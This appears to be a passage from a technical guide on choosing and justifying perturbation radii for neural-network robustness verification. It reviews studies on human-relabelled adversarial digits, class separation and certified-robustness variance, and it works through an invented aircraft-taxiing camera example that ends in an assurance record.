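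ε*(x) is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the correct label of x. A network is too sensitive if its answer changes under a smaller perturbation. It makes an invariance-based error if it keeps its answer when a larger perturbation has changed the correct label, for example by turning an image of a 3 into a 5. A network proved robust at a radius above ε*(x) therefore makes at least one invariance-based error.

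The network receives only the image, so if the same image can come from two aircraft positions that need different answers, no network can be right in both cases. This is true even when the change comes from a cloud, which does not move the aircraft and so arguably leaves the correct answer the same however much the image changes.

### Digits that change within the usual radius

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, looked for invariance-based errors in MNIST at the common L∞ radius of 0.3. They matched each of 100 test images with a training image of a different digit, and could shift, rotate or resize the training image slightly to improve the match. They then changed each pixel in the test image by at most 0.3 towards its value in the matched image. Forty people labelled the modified images, mixed with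 unmodified digits.

In the paper's table, people labeled 21% of these images as a different digit. The text gives a lower count. People agreed that the digit had changed on 14 images and that it had not on 74. By either count, a radius of 0.3 exceeds the upper limit for a substantial minority of MNIST images.

People don't round pixel values when they read a digit, which weakens the argument that MNIST tolerates any radius below 0.5 because rounding recovers the original digit. For example, a perturbation of 0.4 can dim the ink of a 1 to 0.6 and add new strokes at 0.4. A person may then read a 4, while a network that rounds its input still receives a 1.

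Tramèr and colleagues, the same five researchers, extended the study to a radius of 0.4. One of them also altered 50 test images by hand, using an editor that enforced the limit on each pixel. They counted an image as changed if at least 70% of the people who labelled it agreed on a new digit.

| L∞ radius | Changed by algorithm | Changed by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

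At a radius of 0.4, the algorithm missed most of the label changes that a person could make, so a low success rate for an automated search is weak evidence that a radius is safe. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) also found that the algorithm from earlier work assigns wrong labels to some of its own images, and used human labels instead.

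Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network whose developers had proved that it gives the recorded label on at least 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 images altered by the algorithm, the network kept the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched the one people gave only 63% of the time. On the hand-altered images, the labels matched 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even on images that people read as other digits.

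Robust training made this problem worse. On the images that people relabelled at radius 0.3, an ordinary network gave the same label as people 33% of the time, and a network trained to withstand attacks at that radius never did. Networks trained at larger radii matched people's labels less often.

Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal the problem, because MNIST digits are centred and straightened, and the test set contains few images like the altered ones. A network can also rely on features that predict the label only within the dataset. For example, the number of bright pixels is generally a poor clue to whether a digit is an 8, but in MNIST it is a fairly good one and remains so after changes of 0.4.

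### Distances between images of different classes

A team without a human panel can measure the distances between its differently labelled images. If two such images are a distance d apart in L∞, the image halfway between them is d/2 from each. A classifier can't give the halfway image both labels, so no classifier can label both images correctly and keep each label constant within radius d/2.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured these distances for four datasets, including SVHN (photographed house numbers) and a subset of ImageNet. The last column below shows half of each distance.

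| Dataset | Radius they list as typical | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

Every typical radius is below half the smallest distance, and so is the larger MNIST radius of 0.3. Yang and colleagues also prove that if all inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class can be both fully accurate and robust at radius r. An input that moves by at most r is still within r of its own class and at least r from every other, so its label need not change. Yang and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict on these datasets.

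The theorem depends on the distance between full classes, including every image that could belong to them, but the measurements cover only collected images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Adding images cannot increase the smallest distance, so the distance measured on a sample is either exact or too large. On MNIST, half the measured distance is 0.369, yet people already saw different digits at 0.3. Distances between samples can therefore show that a radius is too large but not that it is small enough.

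The minimum is also sensitive to errors in the dataset. SVHN contains a duplicated image with conflicting labels, which makes the smallest distance zero and would rule out any radius. Yang and colleagues removed three of the 73,257 training images to get a minimum of 0.094. A team that does the same should look at each image it removes, because two nearly identical images with different labels may be truly ambiguous.

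Even well-separated images may be hard to classify. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) notes that an image can be closer to an image from another class than to other images in its own class. Separation is also a poor guide to choosing a training radius. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) found that the training radius that gave the best overall accuracy was about twice the separation-based value on a simple two-dimensional problem, but less than a fifth of it on CIFAR-10.

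### The radius at which every classifier must fail

The smallest distance depends on one pair of images. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, instead calculated how many images conflict at each radius. Two images from different classes conflict at radius ε if they are at most 2ε apart, and a classifier can be robustly correct on at most one of them. A program pairs up as many conflicting images as it can, using each image only once. If there are k images per class and the program finds m pairs, then

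lowest possible error = m / 2k.

With 2,000 images per class and 200 conflicting pairs, any classifier must fail on at least 200 of the 4,000 images, or 5%. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that some classifier achieves this minimum, so the result depends only on the data and the radius.

They applied the method to two classes from each dataset. Under the L∞ norm, the lowest possible error on MNIST was almost always zero until a radius of 0.5, where no classifier can do better than guessing. On CIFAR-10, the lowest possible error rose above zero only after a radius of 0.2, or 51 grey levels.

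Bhagoji and colleagues suggest using this calculation to decide whether a radius is big or small. It can reliably show that a radius is too large, because no improvement in training can overcome a conflict between images. But it is far too lenient to justify accepting a radius. At 0.4 on MNIST, the minimum error it gives is almost zero, although people relabelled 88% of the hand-altered digits. The calculation only counts conflicts between images in the dataset, which does not include the altered digits.

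Failure to train a robust network is not evidence that the radius has passed the upper limit either. On CIFAR-10 with an L2 constraint, robust training stopped working beyond a radius of 1.5, well below the calculated radius at which no classifier can do better than guessing.

### What people see at 8/255

An L∞ radius of 8/255, the usual benchmark for CIFAR-10, is less than a third of the limit that the distances between classes suggest. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer et al., 2024) tested whether people could still recognise the images after an attack at this radius. The paper's best network labelled 73.71% of the 10,000 test images correctly under attack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong.

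Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of four people labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had produced what looked like an object of another class. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

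Assuming people would recognise every image the network got right, their average accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.46%. That is close to the plateau of about 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues predict for networks with unlimited training data and computing power. So some of the errors reported for networks at 8/255 occur because the specification requires the wrong label.

There were few raters, and they knew the purpose of the study. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and the raters misjudged some of them even without an attack. The 7.3% could therefore be too high or too low. The attack was also designed to fool a network, not people, and Bartoldson and colleagues warn that the accuracy figures do not represent human performance under attack. A search aimed at people would probably find more label changes within 8/255.

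Less formal evidence supports the same conclusion. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes showing images attacked at 8/255 to a lecture audience, who mostly chose the attacker's intended label. For example, they saw a house as a road and the sea as a mountain. They had to choose from a limited list of classes, which may have made them more likely to pick the intended label.

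Whether a perturbation changes what people see depends on its pattern as well as its size. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), people saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine animal categories. Perturbations designed with ordinary networks barely affected their answers, but those designed with robustly trained networks, at an L2 size of 30, moved about 90% of the answers away from the original category. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a perturbation of that size would change each channel value by about 20 grey levels. A panel that sees only random noise would therefore set the upper limit on the radius much too high.

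*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey in which 330 people judged whether images had been altered, at radii from 1/255 to 8/255. The radius at which people notice a change is not the upper limit, because a noticeably altered image of a dog can still look like a dog.

| Evidence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Common benchmark radius | 0.3 | 0.031 |
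| Half the smallest distance between classes | 0.369 | 0.106 |
| No classifier can be fully correct on two chosen classes | 0.5 | Just above 0.2 |
| People saw a changed or unclear class | At 0.3, on 14% to 21% of images | At 0.031, on about 7% of images |

### Tasks that people cannot judge by eye

Human panels suit tasks that people do by eye, and their results apply only to images like those tested. A panel cannot judge whether a set of 216 structural loads still implies the same stress, and a pilot cannot determine a position from the taxiing network's 128 averaged brightness values.

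For physical quantities, a trusted calculation can replace the panel. Consider again the stress that equals the difference between two opposing loads of 100 and 80, with an output tolerance of 1. If both loads may change by a fraction p of their size, the correct stress can change by

100p + 80p = 180p,

which reaches the tolerance at p = 1/180, or 0.56%. The upper limit for that part is therefore a band of 0.56%, about a ninth of the 5% band in the Airbus specification. Where a slow simulation produces the correct outputs, engineers can search it for the smallest input change that moves the output by more than the tolerance. The search gives an upper estimate of the limit, since a better search might find a smaller change, and it is only as reliable as the simulation.

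### Inputs near a boundary

Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits were easier to turn into each other than others, and doubted that one radius could suit a whole dataset. Any dataset with a sharp boundary between classes has this problem. For the obstacle that counts as "near" up to 100 metres away and "far" beyond that, the upper limit on the radius is the distance to the boundary.

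Suppose the obstacles are spread evenly between 0 and 200 metres and the rangefinder can be wrong by up to 5 metres. The 5% of obstacles between 95 and 105 metres are so close to the 100-metre boundary that their label cannot be correct and also stay constant when the reading shifts by up to 5 metres. So no classifier can be robustly correct on more than 95% of obstacles, even though one with exact readings could be right on all of them. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) proves a general version of this result. The Bayes error is the error that remains even for the best possible classifier, because the same input can belong to more than one class. A robustness requirement makes the unavoidable error larger because, as *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) explains, forcing each prediction to agree with its neighbours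 adds a second source of error.

Shrinking the radius near the boundary would leave part of the rangefinder's error uncovered, so the team has to relax the output requirement instead. The specification can accept either label within 5 metres of the boundary, or it can move the zone of accepted mistakes to the side of the boundary where mistakes do less harm.

| True distance | Either label near the boundary | Zone moved to the safe side |
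|---|---|---|
| Up to 95 m | Near | Near |
| 95 to 100 m | Either | Near |
| 100 to 105 m | Either | Either |
| 105 to 110 m | Far | Either |
| Over 110 m | Far | Far |

A network can meet the specification in the last column by outputting "near" for every reading up to 105 metres. An obstacle at 100 metres or less never gives a higher reading, so the network never labels a near obstacle as far, but it may raise a false alarm for an obstacle between 100 and 110 metres away. If missing a near obstacle is the hazard, this is the better specification.

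### The taxiing aircraft's centreline

On the invented taxiway, the painted line runs along a strip of dark asphalt, with lighter concrete on either side. The image values that contain the line mix bright paint with dark asphalt and average 140. The surrounding pavement averages 120, only 20 grey levels darker, so a box of radius 10 grey levels (0.039) contains an image in which both are 130 and the line disappears. At the measured radius of 15.12, the box also contains images in which the line is darker than the pavement, at about 125 against 135.

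Suppose the team has one nominal image from 2.5 m left of the centreline and another from 2.5 m right of it, and the line is the only thing in view that reveals the position. Both boxes contain the same image without a line. The network's estimate on that image must be within 1.2 m of its estimate on each nominal image, so the two nominal estimates can be at most 2.4 m apart. The true positions are 5 m apart and the network's ordinary error is at most 0.8 m on each image, so the nominal estimates must also be at least 3.4 m apart, and no network can satisfy both requirements.

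Even if each value has its own width, the perturbations can close the gap of 20 between the line and the pavement. Exposure and residual noise together allow the line's values to fall by 15.12 and the pavement's to rise by 13.12, a combined change of 28.24.

The measurements themselves do not include an erased line, because exposure, the main source of error, brightens or darkens the whole image together. The team therefore replaces the box with the gain-and-residual set

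x = g·x₀ + e, with 0.9 ≤ g ≤ 1.1 and −1.12 ≤ eᵢ ≤ 1.12,

where g is the exposure gain and e contains the noise and rounding. On a scale from 0 to 1, the residual limit is 0.0044. The smallest contrast between line and pavement is now

0.9 × 20 − 2 × 1.12 = 15.76 grey levels.

The sets around the two nominal images no longer overlap. Every image in the first set is at least 15.76 levels brighter where the first nominal image has its line than where the second nominal image has its line. In the second set, the difference is reversed. The new set covers everything the team measured, and the answer can still be recovered from every image in it.

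The result depends on the nominal image. If the paint has worn until the line is only 2 grey levels brighter than the pavement, a gain of 0.9 reduces the contrast to 1.8, and a residual of 1.12 on each side, a total of 2.24, can hide the line. The line is sure to stay visible only if its original contrast is above 2.24/0.9, or about 2.5 grey levels. The team has to check this for every nominal image and treat stretches of badly worn paint separately.

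### When the required radius exceeds the upper limit

The measurements can be correct even when the upper limit is below the required radius. If the taxiing team had cut its box to 9 grey levels, the specification would no longer have allowed an erased line, but it would have covered exposure errors of only (9 − 1.12)/140, or 5.6%, instead of 10%, and the camera would still have produced the larger errors.

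The team should first ask whether the measured disturbance could produce the inputs that cause the conflict. If it could not, the set has the wrong shape, and a tighter set built from the same measurements may remove the conflict, as it did for the centreline. A computer can check for conflicts between pairs of nominal images whose answers are incompatible. Two gain-and-residual sets overlap only if some gains g and g′ make g·x₀ and g′·x₀′ differ by at most 2.24 at every value, and searching for such gains is a small optimisation problem with two unknowns. Passing the check on collected images does not prove that the set is small enough, for the same reason that distances between samples do not.

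If the disturbance could produce the conflicting inputs, no change of shape will help. Thick fog can really hide the line. The team then has to change the system or what it asks of the network:

- Reduce the disturbance. Tightening the exposure check from 10% to 5%, for example, would shrink the required box to 8.12 grey levels, below the 10 that erase the line, but the system would discard more frames.
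- Add information, such as a second sensor that can locate the aircraft in fog.
- Relax the output requirement, for example by letting the system report that it cannot see the line and stop the aircraft.
- Exclude the condition from operation and add a monitor that detects it.

If none of these is possible and the team reduces the radius anyway, it has to reduce the coverage it claims. If 1 frame in 50 has an exposure error above 5.6%, the box of 9 grey levels covers at most 98% of frames instead of 99.99%, and the team has to address the remaining 2% another way in the safety case.

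## Comparing the required radius with what the network achieves

The taxiing team has a perturbation set that covers its measurements and keeps the centreline visible. It still has to check whether a trained network stays within the 1.2 m tolerance over that set, and by how much it passes or fails. To measure that margin it needs the achieved radius, which researchers have computed for whole classes and for single inputs.

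### One bound for a whole class

*Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* computes one number for each class of a classifier. It measures a change by the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes in all the values. The bound for class m is the largest number Φ for which this holds:

for every input that the network assigns to m with confidence, and every change with an L1 size below Φ, m stays among the k most probable classes.

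"With confidence" means that the probability of m is at least α times that of any other class. If α were 1, m would tie with another class on some of these inputs. With k = 1, a tie already counts as m losing first place, so the bound would be zero.

In classifiers, a probability ratio of α usually corresponds to a score lead of ln α. For the three-input network from the first section, α = 1.35 means that A leads B by at least 0.3. The first input changes that lead by 3 per unit, more than the other inputs do, so the smallest L1 change that erases a lead of 0.3 is a change of 0.1 in the first input. With k = 1, the bound for A is 0.1, and it applies to every input point where A leads by at least 0.3.

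For larger networks, the paper turns the search into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns can only be 0 or 1. The 0-or-1 unknowns indicate whether each ReLU passes its value on or outputs zero. The solver also finds the nearest input that breaks the property, which developers can add to the training data.

The bound covers every possible input, including pixel patterns that no camera would record, so a meaningless image can determine its value. A single number per class also does not show how much the images in the class differ. A safety team learns more from a separate radius for each nominal input.

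### Searching for the critical epsilon

A binary search finds the achieved radius of one input. Suppose an engineer knows that the three-input network fails at an L∞ radius of 0.3 and tests the midpoint of the remaining interval each time:

| Radius tested | Verdict | Critical epsilon lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 0.150 | Falsified | 0 and 0.150 |
| 0.075 | Falsified | 0 and 0.075 |
| 0.0375 | Verified | 0.0375 and 0.075 |
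| 0.0563 | Falsified | 0.0375 and 0.0563 |
| 0.0469 | Verified | 0.0469 and 0.0563 |

The true value is 0.05, and each further call halves the interval. The search works because a proof at one radius also holds at every smaller one.

When a verifier call is unresolved, the engineer can't tell which half of the search interval contains the critical epsilon. If the calls at 0.0469 and 0.0563 had both timed out, the engineer would know only that the critical epsilon is at least 0.0375 and below 0.075, and the team could claim a radius of 0.0375.

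Attacks can lower the upper bound on the critical epsilon without a verifier. If an attack finds a counterexample, the critical epsilon must be smaller than that counterexample's distance from the nominal input, which may be well below the radius searched. A failed attack does not prove that the network is robust at the radius searched, so attacks alone cannot establish an achieved radius.

### How critical epsilons are distributed

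Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, applied this search to 12 fully connected MNIST networks with ordinary training. They used the first 100 training and first 100 test images, excluding the images each network misclassified, and tested radii from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002. Each call could run for up to an hour. On the training images, the search took an average of 2.7 hours per image with one call at a time and 1.9 hours with two in parallel. Of 2,301 network-image pairs, only 61 ended with an interval wider than the step size because calls had failed or timed out.

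The results differ depending on whether one looks at the weakest image or the average. Two of the networks, listed as "net" and "relu_4_1024", gave these values on the training images:

| Network | Lowest critical epsilon | Mean | Robust at 0.012 | Robust at 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| net | 0.013 | 0.042 | 100% | 49% |
| relu_4_1024 | 0.005 | 0.073 | 93% | 66% |

The second network has the higher mean but is the worse choice if the required radius is 0.012. A team that doesn't know its required radius therefore can't tell which network is better.

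For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test found no conflict with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. It also found no significant difference between training and test images. Bosman and colleagues conclude that a modest sample may be enough to describe a network's robustness on unseen images.

That conclusion is weaker for the lowest values, which matter most for safety, because the test compares whole distributions and is not sensitive to a few extreme values. For "net", the mean hardly changed between training and test images (0.042 and 0.038), but the lowest value fell from 0.013 to 0.005, so the network was robust at a radius of 0.012 on every training image but not on every test image. Most of the networks that Bosman and colleagues trained to withstand attacks did not fit a log-normal distribution either, and a safety team is likely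 to use a network trained this way.

The method also becomes less precise for larger or more robust networks. On traffic signs, failed verifier calls widened the intervals for 85% to 100% of the images on every convolutional network tested. On CIFAR-10, the verifier could not resolve any radius for 60% of the images on one robustly trained network.

### Variation between networks that differ only in their seed

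A number called the seed determines a network's random starting weights and, usually, the random order of its training images. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in their seeds. They stopped training each network when its test accuracy reached 99.4%, then tried to verify its robustness on 100 test images.

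| Dataset | Radius | Mean number of images verified | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3 | 6.0 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1 | 11.8 |

The best and worst MNIST networks were up to 83 images apart, although the standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.057 percentage points. The networks for the second dataset classify photographs of the Martian surface by whether they show frost. Le and Cao also checked 11 papers that claimed improvements in certified robustness. The largest improvement was 9.85 percentage points, and none of the papers reported confidence intervals.

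The spread results partly from the radii they chose. They tested the range in which the average falls from high to low, where small differences between networks change many verdicts. At a much smaller radius, nearly every network would pass on nearly every image. Each call was also limited to five minutes, so some of the variation may reflect how easy a network is to verify.

A team might respond by training ten networks and keeping the most robust one. Le and Cao call this unsound because it tunes the network on the images meant to test it. The proofs remain valid because they don't depend on how the team picked the network, but the share of images verified is no longer a fair estimate of the share for other images. On MNIST, networks that did well on 50 of the images also did well on the other 50, with a correlation of at least 0.966. On the Mars images, the correlation was as low as 0.311.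 A team that selects a network this way should report results on images it did not use for the selection.

### Why the achieved radius cannot be the requirement

In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues propose summarising a distribution of critical epsilons by a low quantile. The user chooses a permitted error σ, such as 5%, and the method returns the radius that all but 5% of correctly classified inputs withstand. In their tests on three MNIST networks, about 200 critical epsilons were enough to reliably tell which of two networks had the larger margin, or about 100 if the values were assumed to be log-normal.

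This is a better summary than the mean for comparing networks. Kielhöfer and colleagues also present it as a way to rely less on an expert to choose ε, because people find an error rate easier to choose than a radius. Setting a safety requirement this way would be a mistake, because 5% of inputs fail by definition at the radius the method returns, whichever network it is applied to. Good and poor networks would both meet the requirement, regardless of what the camera does.

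The achieved radius also changes for reasons unrelated to the hazard, such as retraining or a new seed. On the test images of Bosman and colleagues, the critical epsilons of the same image on two different networks were only moderately correlated, with an average rank correlation of 0.39. A stronger verifier can also raise the achieved radius for the same network. For one convolutional MNIST network in their study, the average gap between the largest radius proved and the smallest radius with a known counterexample was 0.053, and a better verifier could raise the proved radius to anywhere inside that gap.

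If the requirement were set to match the achieved radius, each of these changes would alter the specification, and a network that became more fragile after an update would still pass. The achieved radius is useful for measuring the network's margin relative to a requirement that was already fixed.

### Scaling the whole set by a factor t

The taxiing team's set has two radii, 10% for the gain and 1.12 grey levels for the residual. To get a single margin, the team multiplies both by the same factor t:

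x = g·x₀ + e, with |g − 1| ≤ 0.1t and |eᵢ| ≤ 1.12t for every value i.

At t = 1 this is the required set. The sets grow with t, so a binary search over t works the same way as a binary search over ε. A frame's margin is the largest t at which the network is verified on it, and the frame meets the requirement if its margin is at least 1.

The three-input network shows the calculation. With a gain range of 10% and a residual of 0.01, the smallest lead of A over B is

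1.9(1 − 0.1t) − 0.06t − 1.6 = 0.3 − 0.25t,

which reaches zero at t = 1.2. The network therefore has 20% to spare on that input.

For the taxiing network, the team takes 500 nominal frames and runs the verifier at several values of t. The invented results are:

| t | Verified | Falsified | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 495 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 484 | 9 | 7 |
| **1.0** | **470** | **18** | **12** |
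| 1.2 | 431 | 34 | 35 |
| 1.5 | 352 | 71 | 77 |
| 2.0 | 190 | 168 | 142 |

At the required radius, the network is verified on 94% of the frames. The true share of robust frames is between 94.0% and 96.4%, depending on how many of the 12 unresolved frames are robust.

More than half of the frames are verified even at t = 1.5, so the typical frame looks safe. But 18 frames have a known counterexample inside the required set, and 3 fail even at half its size. Readers could not see this from the median or mean alone, so the team should report the count at t = 1 and the lowest margins, and list the frames they belong to.

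A low quantile is estimated from few frames, so it needs its own confidence interval. The distribution-free method of Kielhöfer and colleagues sorts the margins and uses two of them as the interval's endpoints. For the 5% quantile of 500 frames and 95% confidence, these are the 17th and 36th smallest. In the example, the 17th is between 0.8 and 1.0 and the 36th is between 1.0 and 1.2, so the team can't tell from the data whether 95% of such frames meet the requirement. The sample is also too small to establish much lower failure rates. Even if all 500 frames had been verified, and they were a random sample of operating conditions, the team could claim with 95% confidence only that fewer than 0.6% of frames fail.

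Margins above 1 protect against errors in the measurements. If the exposure error were 12% instead of 10%, the 431 frames verified at t = 1.2 would still be covered. No network should be expected to reach t = 4.7 for a line 20 grey levels brighter than the pavement, because the sets around two incompatible positions begin to overlap there.

### Training at a larger radius than the one required

Developers can try to gain margin by training with a larger perturbation radius than the one they will verify. The margin is useful because training against attacks corrects only the failures that the attacks find, so the network may end up slightly less robust than its training radius suggests.

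The cost is usually accuracy. Bosman and colleagues trained networks with and without attacks at a radius of 8/255 and measured these test accuracies:

| Network | Ordinary training | Single-step attacks | Multi-step attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 80.0% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 92.7% | 85.7% | 79.3% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 54.0% | 36.7% | 51.0% |

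On MNIST, by contrast, they report that training one convolutional network at a radius of 0.3 made it significantly more robust with almost no loss of accuracy.

Training at too large a radius can even reduce the number of inputs verified at a smaller one. Ladner and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained at a radius of 2/255 and the other at 8/255. The network trained at 2/255 is certified on 66.04% of images at that radius. The one trained at 8/255 can't match this because it classifies only 57.19% of images correctly, and an image must be classified correctly to be certified.

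If robust training raises the taxiing network's ordinary error from 0.8 m to 1.0 m, the error budget leaves a tolerance of 1.0 m instead of 1.2 m, and the team has to repeat the verification with the stricter value. A larger perturbation set in training can also hide worn paint. At t = 1.5 the residual can hide any line less than about 4 grey levels brighter than the pavement, compared with 2.5 at t = 1. When the line is hidden, the image no longer shows the position, and training would push the network towards a constant answer. The team could train at, for example, t = 1.1, 1.25 and 1.5, with several seeds each, and compare the networks at t = 1.

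### Responding to the 30 frames that did not pass

The 18 falsified frames need attention first. For each one, the team can keep the gain from the counterexample, replace the worst-case residual with random noise, and run the network again. If the estimate still moves by more than 1.2 m, a change in exposure alone can cause the failure, which could last as long as the exposure error does. If it does not, the failure depends on a particular pattern of noise, which is much less likely to occur.

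**Retraining** addresses the cause but changes the network, so the team has to verify all 500 frames again, not only the 18. If the team adds the counterexamples to the training data, it also needs fresh frames for the final result.

The team could also tighten exposure control. The software already measures a reference panel in every frame and discards frames that are more than 10% off. It could also divide each remaining image by the measured gain. If the panel gives the gain to within 2%, this would reduce the maximum gain error from 10% to 2%. Dividing by a gain as low as 0.9 also enlarges the noise and rounding errors, so the residual limit would rise from 1.12 to about 1.24. The perturbation set would still be much narrower, because the disturbance itself would be smaller. The correction fails if the panel is in sunlight while the pavement is in shadow, so the team would have to measure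 how often that happens.

One response to falsified frames is to narrow the operating conditions. Suppose 60 of the 500 frames show wet pavement, including 12 of the 18 falsified frames. If the aircraft doesn't taxi by camera on wet pavement, 440 frames remain, of which 6 are falsified. The crew or a sensor has to be able to recognise the excluded condition in advance, and the 6 remaining failures still need another response.

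**The team could add a monitor** that rejects frames in which the line is too faint or the pavement too reflective, and stops the aircraft when it rejects several in a row. The team has to show that the monitor catches the kinds of frame that failed, testing it on frames that were not used to design it. If the monitor misses one wet frame in ten, a tenth of the wet-frame problem remains.

**Running the tool longer** can help only with the 12 unresolved frames. Even if all of them were verified, the 18 counterexamples would remain. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a faster search can help. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN split a hard problem by fixing one ReLU after another as active or inactive, until each piece is simple enough to prove. Along each sequence of splits, the pieces become provable at some depth, which the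 paper calls the verdict boundary (a search depth, not a perturbation radius). The paper's tool estimates this depth and jumps towards it, skipping the steps in between.

On 500 problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, the faster version of the tool cut the average verification time by 17% to 29% compared with α,β-CROWN, depending on the network. It resolved 385 problems, only 14 more than α,β-CROWN, and left 115 unresolved. A third tool, Oliva, which searches mainly for counterexamples, proved fewer properties but found 44 counterexamples, compared with 7 for α,β-CROWN. Running a different kind of tool on the 12 unresolved frames may therefore be more productive than running the same one for longer. The team can also split the range of gains into narrow pieces and verify each separately.

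Until one of these attempts succeeds, the team should count the unresolved frames as not verified.

Shrinking the perturbation set to t = 0.8 raises the number of verified frames from 470 to 484, but the aircraft is as likely to leave the taxiway as before. The camera still produces exposure errors of up to 10%, and the specification no longer covers all of them. Raising the output tolerance has the same problem unless the team has found slack in the error budget, for example by measuring a smaller steering error. Switching to a probabilistic specification because the worst-case one failed has the same problem too.

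The perturbation set can legitimately shrink if new measurements show that the disturbance is smaller than the team thought, provided the team would have accepted the same measurements had they made the set larger. Recordings are weak evidence if the team makes them only after verification fails and only of the source that caused the failure, because a team that stops measuring once the network passes is again fitting the radius to the network.

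## Writing the justification and having it assessed

The taxiing team has a perturbation set built from measurements, a check that the centreline stays visible throughout the set, and verification results for 500 frames. An assessor who took no part in the work, such as a regulator or a customer's safety engineer, must now decide whether to accept them. Agogino and colleagues define evidence as a product of the development work together with statements of fact about it that others can check. For the taxiing camera, the product could be a recording of 30,000 frames of a fixed scene, and the statement could be that only three of its 3.84 million values differed from their averages by more than 0.62 grey levels.

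### The structure of the argument

An assurance argument breaks one main claim into smaller claims, each supported by evidence. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses a notation in which each assumption becomes a side-claim that needs its own justification. This lets an assessor dispute assumptions that a team might otherwise leave unstated.

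For a perturbation radius, the main claim is that a network that meets the specification will withstand the disturbances of real operation as often as the hazard analysis requires. Two smaller claims support it:

1. The perturbation set contains the disturbances expected in operation, at the stated coverage probability.
2. The correct output is constant, or stays within the tolerance, over the whole set.

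For the taxiing aircraft, the evidence and assumptions are as follows.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| The set contains the disturbance in 99.99% of frames | Noise recordings, the rounding rule, and tests of the reference-panel check that discards badly exposed frames | The panel and the pavement receive the same light; the nominal images are almost free of noise; a monitor stops the aircraft in haze or glare or when the lens is dirty |
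| The aircraft's position can be recovered from every image in the set | The calculated contrast between the line and the pavement; a search for incompatible nominal images whose sets overlap | The painted line is not too worn; the collected images resemble those in operation |

Enlarging the set makes the first claim easier to support and the second harder, so a team that changes the radius to fix one claim has to recheck the other.

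Neither claim is about the network. The verifier's results support a third claim, that a particular network meets the specification. Keeping this claim separate lets an assessor accept the perturbation set before any network exists, which prevents the team from fitting the set to the network.

### The record for the taxiing aircraft

The specification for the taxiing network is:

for every nominal image x₀, every gain g from 0.9 to 1.1, and every e with |eᵢ| ≤ 0.0044 for i = 1, …, 128,

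|F(g·x₀ + e) − F(x₀)| ≤ 1.2 m.

The residual limit is 1.12 grey levels divided by 255, rounded up. Rounding down to 0.004 would allow only 1.02 grey levels, which is less than the measured noise and rounding error combined.

The team can fit everything an assessor needs to start with on one page.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | An outer wheel leaves the pavement |
| Output tolerance | 1.2 m, out of 3.0 m to spare on each side |
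| Coverage probability | 99.99% of frames |
| Where the set applies | The 128 averaged brightness values at the network's input, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Sources covered | Pixel noise, rounding, exposure |
| Sources left out | Haze, glare, dirty lens |
| Perturbation set | Gain from 0.9 to 1.1; residual of up to 0.0044 on each value |
| Upper-limit check | A line 20 grey levels brighter than the pavement stays at least 15.76 brighter; a line less than 2.5 brighter can vanish |
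| Date fixed | Before the first verification run, with a version number |
| Verdicts on 500 frames | 470 verified, 18 falsified, 12 unresolved |
| Open items | The 30 frames that did not pass; faults that last longer than a second; a test of the 0.8 m limit on ordinary error near the taxiway edge; a test of the monitor for haze, glare and dirt; shadows that fall on the pavement but not on the panel |

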